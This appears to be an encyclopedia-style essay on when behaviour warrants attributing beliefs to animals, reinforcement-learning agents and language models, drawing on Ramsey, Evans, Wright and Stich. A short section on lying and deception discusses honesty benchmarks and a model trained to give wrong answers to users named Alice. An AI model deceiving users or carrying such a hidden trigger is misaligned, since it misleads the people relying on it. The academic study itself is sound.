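# Behavioural criteria for attributing beliefs to artificial systems

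## What is being claimed when a system is said to believe something?

A behavioural criterion for belief is a rule for deciding, from what an animal or a machine does, whether it believes something. Such a rule is hard to frame partly because of the word "belief". In everyday English, "I believe so" often signals some doubt. Philosophers use the word more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) applies it to the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Belief in this sense does not require reflection. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, and at any given moment they are thinking about almost none of what they believe.

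A person can come to believe that a substance is poisonous by reading the label on a jar. A rat or a chicken that fell ill after eating the substance may then avoid it, and a game-playing program whose score dropped whenever it picked the substance up may stop doing so. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT will say that the substance is poisonous when a user asks. The animals, the program and the language model each do something a believer would do. Whether any of them believes anything depends partly on what one takes a belief to be.

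### The state and its content

Someone who says "The rat believes that this substance is poisonous" makes two claims. The first is that the rat is in a state of believing, rather than, say, a state of nausea set off by a smell. The second is that this state has a particular content: that the substance is poisonous, rather than merely foul-tasting. Philosophers call belief a "propositional attitude" for this reason. The proposition is roughly what a sentence and its German translation both express, and the attitude is the stance someone takes towards it. Either can change while the other stays the same. For example, one person may fear that the substance is poisonous while another doubts that it is and a third hopes that it is.

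Someone can be confident that an animal or machine has a belief but quite unsure what the belief is. The philosopher Donald Davidson discussed a dog that barks up a tree after a squirrel has run up it. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, but the dog may not know that trees have roots or need water, so "tree" seems the wrong word for what it has in mind. Davidson concluded that the dog has no belief at all, because he held that a belief with definite content requires a rich network of other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics answered that dogs know a good deal about trees that people neglect, such as how they smell, and that a person who knows no chemistry can believe boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it. If the critics are right, the human word "poisonous" may fit the rat's state only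 approximately, and the state may still be a belief. Similarly, a program that may lack the concept of poison could still believe something cruder, such as that touching the substance loses it points.

### Why behaviour needs a desire

Beliefs persist even when they aren't affecting thought or behaviour. In this they resemble what philosophers call dispositions, which are standing tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry, and it manifests that disposition when it dissolves. Similarly, a person who has read on a jar's label that the contents are poisonous still believes this while asleep. She may manifest the belief the next day by moving the jar out of a child's reach. Some manifestations are inward, such as a flash of alarm on seeing the jar open.

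How a belief affects behaviour depends on what the believer wants. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry and also believes that umbrellas keep off water. If three people believe that a jar contains poison, one who wants to live may leave it alone, one who wants to kill rats may spread the contents in the cellar, and a murderer may put them in soup. Different beliefs can also lead to the same behaviour. Someone may leave the jar alone because she thinks the powder is poisonous or because she thinks it is expensive. An observer who sees only that she avoids it cannot tell which belief she is acting on without knowing, or fixing, what she wants.

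In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett describes belief, desire and behaviour as a triangle: a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. He illustrates this with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and closes the switch. Ned Block had described a vending machine that gives a Coke for a nickel only when it is in a certain state, and had called that state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that this example leaves out belief, since the machine does nothing because it "thinks" the act will bring it a nickel. But he does not think that outwardly fitting the triangle is enough for belief either. He denies that the thermostat believes anything, because a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains everything it does without any mention of goals.

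### Four views of belief

Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a system for it to believe something. The four views most relevant here differ in how far behaviour can settle the question.

According to representationalism, to believe that a substance is poisonous is to have a stored representation with that content, available for use in inference and in working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers sometimes speak metaphorically of a "belief box" that holds such representations. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner language, while others think of them as more like maps. Most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the core of this view. For a representationalist, behaviour can be evidence of belief but never proof, because a system with no such representation might behave in the same way. The standard example is a chess program that almost always brings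 its queen out early, although nothing in its code represents that policy and the habit emerges from many other instructions.

**Functionalism.** According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contemporary discussion of belief took shape when functionalism arrived in the mid-twentieth century. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, much as a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does for a computer, whatever it is made of. Reading the label, or seeing someone collapse after a sip, would normally cause the belief about the jar. Together with a wish to live, that belief causes an intention not to drink. Together with the belief that the soup contains the powder, it causes the belief that the soup is dangerous. If the believer is willing to speak frankly, it also causes them to assert what they believe. An experimenter can test many of these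 links by controlling what a system perceives and watching what it does. Links between inner states are harder to test, since they may not show in behaviour. Functionalism is also compatible with other views, since Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies, whatever mechanism produces them. On Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Early dispositionalists hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone, but they failed because no list of behaviours fits everyone who believes, for example, that it will rain. Later dispositionalists allow desires and other beliefs into the definition. Many also include tendencies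 to think and feel. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel counts being disposed to feel surprise on finding no beer in the fridge as part of believing that there is some. On any version, a single act proves little, because the belief lies in what the system would do across many circumstances, most of which never arise. But each further circumstance that an experimenter tries reveals part of the belief itself, and for dispositionalists who leave feelings out, the belief contains nothing beyond this pattern that the tests could miss.

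Interpretationism holds that a system has particular beliefs and desires just in case the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Daniel Dennett, who with Davidson is the view's best-known defender, compares three ways of predicting. We can predict a diver's arc from physics, and that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill from knowing what hearts are for. We can predict that a neighbour will board up her windows and stock up on food by supposing that she believes a hurricane is coming and wants to be safe. Dennett counts a system as a believer when this third method captures patterns that the other two miss. This condition excludes thermometers, but he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would meet it.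 Behaviour can prove more on this view than on any other, since being predictable in this way is all there is to believing. However, two incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may predict a system's actions equally well, and both Dennett and Davidson concede that there may then be no fact about which set the system really has.

Suppose the rat avoids the substance in every situation anyone can devise, and does so in ways that make sense given what it wants at the time. That is enough for an interpretationist to call the rat a believer, but a representationalist would still want to know what is stored in its brain.

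### Three kinds of artificial system

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns which actions to take from numerical rewards and penalties. At each step it receives a description of its situation and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward or penalty. The learning procedure then makes actions with good results more likely in similar situations. In a simple game where stepping on a green square loses the agent ten points, it will walk round the green squares after enough penalties, although nobody has programmed that rule. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that even an agent this simple could count as a believer on Stalnaker's theory, provided that it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals, though it is less clear what it would believe about the green squares.

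A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the process in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). The network receives a string of words or word fragments, called tokens, and converts each into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates these lists using information from earlier tokens, so that in "the cat sat", the list for "sat" comes to include information about the cat. The network uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the string and runs the network again.

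Developers first train the network on large amounts of existing text, adjusting its parameters whenever its predictions are wrong. If the model is meant for conversation, people or other AI systems then rate its answers, and developers adjust it further to make highly rated answers more likely. The first phase rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. A model may therefore produce "that substance is poisonous" because similar sentences often follow similar questions in its training text. Goldstein and Levinstein add that tracking the state of the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, so the training objective alone does not show that a model has no beliefs.

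A language agent is a language model to which developers have added a memory and some means of acting, such as a web browser or a code editor. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an early example, a group of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's observations go into a running file in plain English. The language model scores the entries for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One character, whose initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. If such an agent's file contained the sentence "the powder in the blue jar is poisonous", and the agent kept consulting it when making plans, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would regard having that sentence on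 file as the best candidate for the agent's belief that the powder is poisonous. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about agents of this general type. They point out that the goals come from a user's instructions, so any desires an interpreter finds in the agent are parasitic on those instructions.

### Lying and deception

Whether such systems have beliefs matters partly because people cannot describe some of the conduct that worries them most, such as lying, without settling the question. A common definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, made with the intention of deceiving the hearer about its content. No definition is universally accepted, but philosophers have criticised the dictionary definition for requiring the statement to be false, because someone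 who tried to lie but stated the truth by mistake would not count as lying.

Suppose a language model tells a user that a poisonous substance is safe to drink. If the model believed the substance was safe, it made an error. If it believed the substance was poisonous and meant to deceive the user, it lied. If it had no belief on the matter, neither description fits. The model's words and the danger to the user are the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, because better information would correct the error but would not prevent the lie.

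*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to test honesty. It compares what a model asserts under pressure to mislead with what the model believes. It counts a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes the model to lie and the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. This working definition makes belief measurable, but it treats belief as a kind of consistency in the model's outputs, and a representationalist could fairly require more than that.

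What we mean by belief matters even more when we ask whether a system is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. They contrast a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The player acts on a belief about how an opponent will take the bluff, and would act differently if that belief changed. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned habit.

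The dog puzzle also arises with some models. Smith and colleagues mention one that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. They think the model is more likely to be producing a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything. Testing a deception detector requires examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest, and labelling the Alice model requires a judgement about its beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues call such judgements difficult at best for current language models and, at worst, possibly underdetermined.

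## Does a chicken that avoids a caterpillar believe that it is poisonous?

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey introduced the chicken example in *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore on the logical analysis of judgement. Ramsey thought that every judgement involves both "mental factors" and "objective factors". When someone judges that Caesar was murdered, the mental factors include things such as the words or images in the person's mind, and the objective factors include things such as Caesar and murder. Ramsey wanted to know what connects them.

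Before turning to people, Ramsey considered the simpler case of a chicken that abstains from eating a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. He remarked that one can say the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean merely that it abstains for this reason. The mental factors in such a belief would be parts of the chicken's behaviour. They are connected with the caterpillars and with poison in that the actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Ramsey generalised that if a condition p is both necessary and sufficient for certain actions to be useful, those actions might be called a belief that p, and the belief is true if p holds.

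A belief of this kind is useful exactly when it is true. If the chicken's belief is just a way of acting that is useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous, then calling the belief useful amounts to saying that they are poisonous. Ramsey made this point in a footnote, and it gave him a modest version of pragmatism, the view that the meaning or truth of a belief depends on its practical effects.

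### How far Ramsey went

Ramsey was cautious about this. He wrote that it is "possible to say" that the chicken believes, that the pragmatist view "might well be held" to be correct for such cases, and that the actions "might be called" a belief. He used the chicken to show that "belief" is ambiguous, and added that an exact analysis of the relation between the chicken's behaviour and the poison would be very difficult. He did not wish to belittle such beliefs, but he preferred to discuss those that people express in words and consciously assert or deny. He thought the mental side of these verbal beliefs consists of words, spoken or imagined, accompanied by a feeling of belief.

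Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes Ramsey to have ruled out extending the chicken account to beliefs expressed in words. Ramsey's 1927 paper is less definite. He set the chicken aside as a different topic, but at the end of the paper he still claimed that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects. He called this pragmatism "very vague and undeveloped" and said he felt certain of nothing more definite. Moore, in his reply, did not discuss the chicken, and complained that he could not tell which beliefs Ramsey meant to single out as "expressed" in words.

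Ramsey therefore allowed a sense of "belief" in which the chicken believes that the caterpillar is poisonous. He did not claim that a person who has read on a jar's label that the powder inside is poisonous believes it in the same sense.

### Why abstaining is useful

Suppose that eating a safe caterpillar is worth +1 to the chicken, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and abstaining is worth 0. Abstaining then leaves the chicken 10 points better off than eating if the caterpillar is poisonous, and 1 point worse off if it is safe. Abstaining is therefore the better choice exactly when the caterpillar is poisonous, so on Ramsey's proposal it might be called a belief that the caterpillar is poisonous.

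Ramsey did not define "useful", but here it has to mean "better than the alternative". Without some such comparison the example fails, because whether or not the caterpillar is poisonous, abstaining is worth 0 and keeps the chicken from being poisoned.

The same payoffs may fit beliefs with other contents. Perhaps the chicken believes only that the caterpillar tastes foul, or that eating it is followed by illness. As long as every caterpillar the chicken meets is either harmless and mild or poisonous and foul, all three conditions hold in the same cases, and abstaining is useful in exactly those cases. We need other kinds of caterpillars to tell the three beliefs apart. In the table, we assume that the chicken loses the ten points for being ill and none for the taste.

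| Caterpillar | Poisonous? | Tastes foul? | Illness follows? | Eating | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and harmless | No | No | No | +1 | 0 |
| Foul and poisonous | Yes | Yes | Yes | −10 | 0 |
| Foul but harmless | No | Yes | No | +1 | 0 |
| Mild but poisonous | Yes | No | Yes | −10 | 0 |
| Mild and harmless, but an experimenter makes the chicken ill after it eats | No | No | Yes | −10 | 0 |

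"It tastes foul" no longer fits the payoffs, because a chicken that abstains from a foul but harmless caterpillar loses a meal, and one that eats a mild but poisonous caterpillar falls ill. This result depends on the assumption about taste. If a foul taste subtracts 2 points, eating the foul but harmless caterpillar is worth −1, and abstaining becomes the better choice there too. The condition that fits the payoffs would then be "it is poisonous or tastes foul, or illness follows". On this proposal, what the chicken believes varies with what we count as useful to it, and Ramsey did not say whether "useful" means what the chicken wants or what keeps it alive.

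In the last row, which resembles the procedure in some experiments on food aversion, the caterpillar is harmless, but eating it is followed by illness, so abstaining is still the better choice. "It is poisonous" therefore fits only four of the five rows, while "eating it is followed by illness" fits them all. "Eating this is worse than leaving it alone" would fit every row of any such table. If we always preferred the best-fitting condition, every useful act of avoidance would express the same belief, that the thing is better avoided. Ramsey's formula therefore needs some limit on which conditions may count as the contents of beliefs.

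One possible limit comes from theories on which content depends on biological function, several of which Dokic and Engel (2004) discuss in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on the conditions in which the mechanism that uses it did the job evolution selected that mechanism to do. If avoiding such caterpillars helped the chicken's ancestors to survive because the caterpillars were poisonous, then the chicken's state is more plausibly about poison than about taste. The theory is less help in choosing between "poisonous" and "followed by illness", because poison and illness went together for the ancestors too.

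### From the chicken to all beliefs

In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's suggestion into a general theory, success semantics. According to Whyte, whom Nanay quotes, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief would cause in combination with any desire will fulfil that desire. Ramsey had located the chicken's belief in the behaviour itself, but Whyte treats a belief as a state that causes actions. His theory also covers every belief, including those that people put into words.

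The rat-killer and the murderer with the jar of powder have different aims, but both succeed only if the powder is poisonous, so both believe that it is. Dokic and Engel stress that the truth condition is this constant requirement, not the result of the action, which changes with the desire. They also stress that the theory covers the actions a belief would lead to as well as those someone actually performs. The theory does not imply that useful beliefs are true, since a fighter's belief that he will not be injured may be false and still help him to fight well.

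Varying the desire can rule out contents that the chicken's payoffs could not. For example, someone who plans to poison rats with a powder will fail if it merely tastes foul, because the rats will leave it alone. Avoidance alone is the least helpful kind of evidence for working out a belief's content by Whyte's method. Someone who leaves the powder alone because she wants not to be poisoned gets what she wants whether it is poison or sugar. The chicken's abstaining was informative only because the chicken also wanted a meal.

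Degrees of belief raise a further difficulty. With the original payoffs, abstaining is better whenever the chance of poison is above one in eleven. A chicken that put the chance at one in five would expect to lose 1.2 points on average by eating. A person who abstained at such odds would not ordinarily count as believing that the caterpillar was poisonous, and might well say that it was probably safe. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives a case in which the theory assigns a partial belief the wrong content. Ida half-believes something, and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. The success of her action is therefore guaranteed by the opposite of what she half-believes. Dokic and Engel answer that the theory applies to full beliefs, and that a partial belief has the content it would have if the person held it fully. This seems a fair answer where we can tell what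 the person would do if she were sure. But we see only that the chicken abstains, which it would do whether its confidence was 20 per cent or 100.

### Actions that fail through ignorance

Most actions depend on several beliefs. Someone who puts poison in the cellar to kill rats may fail because there are no rats there, even though she was right that the powder was poisonous. Nanay describes the usual reply, which is to consider many actions together, as in solving a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the powder combines with a belief about rats to produce one action, and with a belief about a victim's lunch to produce another. The truth condition of the belief about the powder is what it contributes to the success of all these actions when the other beliefs are true.

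Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that this is still not enough, because actions also fail through ignorance. Suppose I go to the kitchen for cookies with true beliefs about where the cookies and the cupboard are. If the cupboard is locked and that possibility never crossed my mind, I will get no cookies, although I believed nothing false. So the truth of a person's beliefs does not guarantee success. Ignorance can also harm the chicken, which may avoid a poisonous caterpillar but peck at a seed that someone has treated with pesticide.

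Whyte's answer was that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. If the cupboard is locked, this belief is false, so the failure can still be traced to a false belief. Nanay argues that such "no-impediment beliefs" cannot help, however one defines them. If they are beliefs that people need in order to be motivated to act, there is little reason to think they exist. A person who believed that the cupboard was locked might not bother to go, but someone can lack that belief without believing that it is unlocked. People also try things that they think have only a chance of working. If a no-impediment belief is instead defined as whatever belief must be true for the action to succeed, then true beliefs guarantee success only by definition.

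Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee in another way. They agree that nobody considers every possible obstacle before acting. John Perry had pointed out that a person reaching for a glass of water would need a belief about the strength of gravity. But someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining is thereby in a position to know that her eyes are working, even if she never thinks about them. Similarly, Dokic and Engel claim, someone who lifts a glass is thereby in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table. She believes this implicitly, in the sense that her experience of acting would justify the belief if she formed it.

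This reply doesn't cover failures, which are the cases where Whyte's theory needs a false belief. As González de Prado Salas (2018) points out in *Still Unsuccessful*, only success entitles the person to her implicit belief. If the glass is glued down and she fails to lift it, her experience gives her no reason to believe that it was free, so there is no false implicit belief to explain the failure. The objection looks decisive against the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. One could claim instead that true beliefs lead to success in normal circumstances, but then one has to say which circumstances are normal, and Dokic and Engel themselves reject that option.

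### Nanay's simpler states

Nanay gives up both the guarantee of success and the claim that the theory covers beliefs. He applies it only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, a person must represent its position, size and weight, or her hand will go to the wrong place with the wrong grip. Representing them correctly makes success more likely, whatever else she believes. Nanay argues that unknown obstacles are no longer a problem, because the theory now allows that she may still fail, for example if the apple explodes. González de Prado Salas thinks that such obstacles undermine this version too.

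Nanay denies that pragmatic representations are beliefs. He cites a demonstration in which people throw a basketball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and learn to correct their aim. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn. He argues that during this relearning their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while the state that guides the throw changes, so the guiding state is not one of those beliefs.

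Nanay thinks animals must have pragmatic representations because they flee from predators and chase prey, and he presents this view as a return to Ramsey's chicken. But these representations probably don't represent the caterpillar as poisonous. Nanay considers a woman who wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. Slapping Leach and slapping Grant take the same movement, so the same pragmatic representation guides both, and it represents where the man's face is but not who he is. Similarly, a chicken turns its head away from a poisonous caterpillar and from a foul-tasting one with the same movement. By Nanay's reasoning, the state that guides this movement would represent where the caterpillar is, and other states would have to represent that it is poisonous. If the chicken just stands still, there may be no movement for a pragmatic representation to guide.

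### A content, but whose?

With success semantics, we can at best work out what a belief is about once we know that there is one. Dokic and Engel accept this, holding that an organism must already have beliefs and desires that play their normal causal roles before anyone can use Ramsey's idea to identify their contents. For the chicken, the idea yields a short list of candidate contents. "Eating it is followed by illness" fits somewhat better than "it is poisonous", and "it tastes foul" fits only if taste matters to the chicken.

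Ramsey's own wording comes closer to a test for belief, because it counts the useful actions themselves as a belief. But as a test, it would count far too many things as beliefs. Closing the switch is useful if and only if the room is cold, so Bennett's thermostat would believe that the room is cold. A chicken's blink is useful if and only if something is about to strike its eye, so the blink would count as a belief too, though few people would call this reflex one. The philosopher Gareth Evans later raised a similar doubt about a rat that avoids a poisoned food.

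Ramsey's remarks about beliefs expressed in words suggest what the chicken may lack. He observed that no "uniform action" always follows from such a belief, and that it may lead to action only in particular circumstances. But he told us only that the chicken abstains from eating the caterpillar.

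## Why should a belief have to show itself in more than one way?

Gareth Evans's example of the rat came from a question about language. English speakers understand sentences they have never heard before, as if they knew rules for working out a sentence's meaning from its words, although hardly any of them could state such rules. Some philosophers had suggested that speakers know the rules without realising it. In *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981; reprinted in Bermúdez, *Philosophy of Psychology*, 2006), Evans was willing to call this "tacit knowledge", but he denied that it is a kind of belief.

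A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food then avoids it, a reaction known as bait-shyness. The rat's state resembles the belief that the food is poisonous in both its cause and its effect. A sensible person who fell ill after a meal might well come to believe that the food was poisonous, and would then normally avoid it. Evans acknowledged that many philosophers would therefore call the rat's state a belief, but he thought they were overlooking a large difference. The rat only avoids the food, whereas there is no limit to what a person with the belief might do.

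### The argument in steps

Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, restated the argument and suspected it was decisive. The examples in the table below come from Evans and Wright. Each person in them believes the food is poisonous. Each act also requires some further belief, though Evans and Wright spell out only the one about tolerance.

| What the person wants | What else she believes | What she does |
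|---|---|---|
| To stay well | Any amount would make her ill | Leaves the food alone |
| To stay well | Small daily doses build up tolerance | Eats a little every day |
| To keep her family well | They might eat it by mistake | Keeps it away from them |
| To kill an enemy | He will eat what she serves him | Gives it to him |
| To get out of an obligation | A modest dose would only lay her up | Eats a modest amount |
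| To die | A large dose would be fatal | Eats a large amount |

Three of these six people eat the food, so even avoidance doesn't always accompany the belief. The first two want the same thing but behave in opposite ways because they disagree about small doses.

The argument then runs as follows, with the conclusion in Wright's version:

1. A belief affects what someone does only in combination with desires and other beliefs.
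2. The same belief therefore leads to different behaviour when those desires and other beliefs are different.
3. The rat's state leads only to shunning the food.
4. So to say that the rat believes the food to be poisonous adds nothing to saying that it has suffered from the food and now avoids it.

Wright also describes a rat that would change his mind. If she moved some of the food to the place where an aggressor usually feeds, stopped her young from eating it, and slipped some into an experimenter's tea, he thinks we might then begin to have a reason to explain her behaviour by beliefs and desires. Nobody could predict that she would carry the food across the cage just from knowing that she suffered and now avoids it, but the act makes sense if she believes the food is poisonous and wants to be rid of the aggressor.

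### What a believer would do

It is hard to dispute that beliefs combine with desires and other beliefs to produce deliberate action. Some other manifestations of belief depend less on these. Someone who thinks that a powder is harmless will be surprised, whatever she wants, when a person who tastes it collapses. But such reactions only add to the ways a belief can show itself.

Under Evans's proposed range-of-manifestations criterion, a state counts as a belief only if it can show itself in many different ways as desires and other beliefs vary. A believer can meet this criterion without actually behaving in many ways. A woman who lives alone and wants only to stay well may leave a jar of poison on its shelf for forty years, believing all that time that the powder is poisonous but doing nothing about it except keeping away. She differs from the rat in what she would do if, for example, a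 child came to stay. Evans objects that the rat's state does not belong to a system that would produce widely varying behaviour as its projects and other beliefs varied. We may not be able to tell from an animal's past behaviour whether its state meets the criterion.

Someone can have a belief and a suitable desire and still not act on them. Evans imagines a man who wants to kill an enemy, knows of no other way to do it, and believes that a certain substance is poisonous. He may still fail to use it because he "didn't think of it", or because he thought of it but forgot what to do when the time came. We would not conclude that he lacked the belief. But if a rat thought to have a simple disposition to avoid a food ate it when offered it, we would start to doubt that it had the disposition. So an observer looking for a wide range of behaviour should not give up after one missed opportunity.

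### What counts as another way?

Evans and Wright describe a hypothetical rat to suit their argument. Neither reports an experiment showing that real rats only shun the food, and whether they do is an empirical question. Even the rat they describe could shun it by turning its head away, walking round the dish or leaving the room. If these counted as three different ways of showing a belief, the criterion would be far too easy to meet.

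Wright's example of a homing pigeon shows why a state that shows itself in only one way should not count as a belief. A pigeon released in an unfamiliar place finds its way home, flying in a different direction from each place of release. Wright suggests we might explain this with a theory that derives the direction the bird should fly from what it can sense. He calls it ludicrous to think that pigeons know such a theory, since they would use the information only to get home. The theory would explain the bird as a sophisticated mechanism. On this description, the pigeon's flight depends on where it is, but not on what else it wants or believes.

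According to Wright, John Campbell objected in 1982 that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the plot of Dickens's *Bleak House*, serves few projects. It doesn't help anyone poison an enemy or protect a family. If a belief must be useful for many purposes, it seems that someone who has read the novel may not have any beliefs about its plot.

Wright replies that Campbell should instead ask whether the behaviour that the knowledge explains would change if the person's other beliefs and desires changed. A reader who knows which character commits the murder in *Bleak House* may tell a friend, keep quiet so as not to spoil the ending, or lie to a rival before a quiz. If she learns that the friend has already finished the book, she may start talking freely. Wright makes the same point about the rules of meaning. A linguist who has learned them explicitly can assert them, lie about them, deny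 them sarcastically or say nothing.

The reply seems right, but it makes the criterion very easy for speakers to satisfy. A person can assert, deny or conceal almost anything she can put into words, depending on what she wants. A rat can't speak, so if its state can affect a range of behaviour, that range must show in other ways.

Wright also asks whether a state with narrow effects might be better described as an intention than as a belief. The intention to avoid eating something seems to show itself only in not eating it. Wright answers that this confuses carrying out an intention with manifesting it. Someone who intends to avoid the poison may throw away the wrong jar because she misremembers where the poison is. Her mistake still manifests the intention, since she did what she believed would help. If she discovers the mistake, she can try something else. Wright thinks these misguided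 attempts and changes of plan distinguish an intention from a mere disposition. So calling the rat's state an intention to avoid the food would face the same difficulty as calling it a belief.

### Does "belief" add nothing?

The conclusion about the rat depends on how well "it suffered and now avoids the food" can replace "it believes the food is poisonous". No such replacement works for a person, because she may have found out by falling ill, reading a label or watching someone collapse. Evans notes that this variety, too, depends on her other beliefs, since she learns from a label only if she trusts it.

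Without the belief, we would need eighteen separate tendencies, one linking each of these three ways of finding out to each of the six acts in the table. If we suppose that there is a belief in between, nine links are enough, with three leading into it and six leading out. The rat has one kind of experience and one kind of response, so a single tendency links them, and adding a belief would only replace that one link with two.

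This supports Wright's claim that the word "belief" adds nothing to an explanation of the rat's behaviour. It does not prove that the rat has no belief, because a description can be true even if it adds nothing. For example, it is true that a scarlet coat is red, but this tells us nothing new if we already know that the coat is scarlet.

An interpretationist such as Dennett counts a system as a believer only when treating it as one captures patterns that other methods miss, so for him, if the ascription to the rat is idle, it is also false. Evans also gives a representationalist a reason to doubt that the rat has a belief, because he treats its narrow behaviour as evidence about the causes of that behaviour. He says that the differences between the rat's state and the person's suggest that "fundamentally different mechanisms are at work". This inference could be mistaken, and evidence about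 the rat's brain could outweigh it.

### A lack of belief or a lack of desires?

Wright's explanation of the rat's behaviour weakens the argument. Wright says that the only desire we are prepared to attribute to the rat in this context is to avoid distress, so its "belief" is expressed only by shunning the substance. But if the rat does nothing else because it has no other relevant desire, a rat that did have the belief might behave the same way.

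A person who has lost every desire except to avoid distress might read on a label that a powder is poisonous. She has no interest in killing anyone and does not care what happens to her family, so the belief is useful to her only for avoiding distress. She leaves the powder alone and does nothing else about it, yet it would be odd to conclude that she no longer believes what she read.

However, even this person's behaviour would change if her other beliefs did. If she saw someone stir the powder into her soup, she would leave the soup. If a doctor persuaded her that small doses would protect her from a worse illness later, she might start taking them. She would have the same single desire throughout. The rat that Evans describes would do neither of these things, because its state does not combine with other beliefs at all. A lack of desires therefore explains only part of its narrow behaviour.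 (It would prove little if the rat refused soup that smelled of the powder, since Wright already allows that the disposition may extend to foods that look or smell similar.)

Real rats have other desires, such as for food and water, and mothers look after their young. Suppose a mother avoids a food but lets her pups eat it. We can't tell from her behaviour why she doesn't stop them. She may not believe that the food is poisonous. She may care about the pups and believe that the food is bad for her, but have no idea that what made her ill would make them ill too. Or she may have all the relevant beliefs and fail to put them together, like the man who didn't think of using the poison.

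A fair test therefore has to use a desire the animal is known to have, and other beliefs for which there is separate evidence. The animal's behaviour should then change without new training. If a mother kept her pups from the food only after several litters had fallen ill, she might have learned a second habit. If she kept them from it the first time they came across it, having already seen that what sickens her also sickens them, her behaviour would be much harder to explain without a belief.

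### Availability to inference

Beliefs also lead to other beliefs, and this can happen whatever the believer wants. Someone who believes that a powder is poisonous, and that the shopkeeper lied if it is, may conclude that the shopkeeper lied, even if she has no plans for the powder or the shopkeeper.

Three years before Evans's paper, Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) used inference to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, with suitable additional beliefs, almost any belief can play a part in an inference to almost any other. A belief therefore has a huge number of possible routes to other beliefs, while a subdoxastic state has few. Stich did not claim that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe, or that all their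 inferences are valid.

Stich illustrates the distinction with an experiment in which E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the girl in the retouched photograph more attractive, but could not say why, and generally could not point to any difference between the pictures. Something in them had presumably registered the size of the pupils, but Stich argues that they did not believe the pupils were larger. A man who believed this, and who also noticed that her earlobes were larger, might have concluded that several of her features were enlarged. The state that affected the men's judgement of her looks was unlikely to contribute to any such conclusion.

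The same contrast appears in depth perception. Bela Julesz showed people random patterns of black and white dots, with one copy for each eye. People saw no depth when the copies were identical, but when Julesz moved part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Stich assumes that some state in the visual system represents the displacement of the dots. That state can lead to the belief that some dots look nearer, and perhaps to a few other beliefs about what the person sees. But someone who believed that a dot was displaced by that amount could have learned it from an instrument or a trustworthy informant, and could combine that belief with others on any subject.

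Stich gives an example about the rules of grammar. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that English has the rule, you are likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your brain merely uses the rule to process sentences, you will not draw that conclusion, even though information about the rule is stored in your head.

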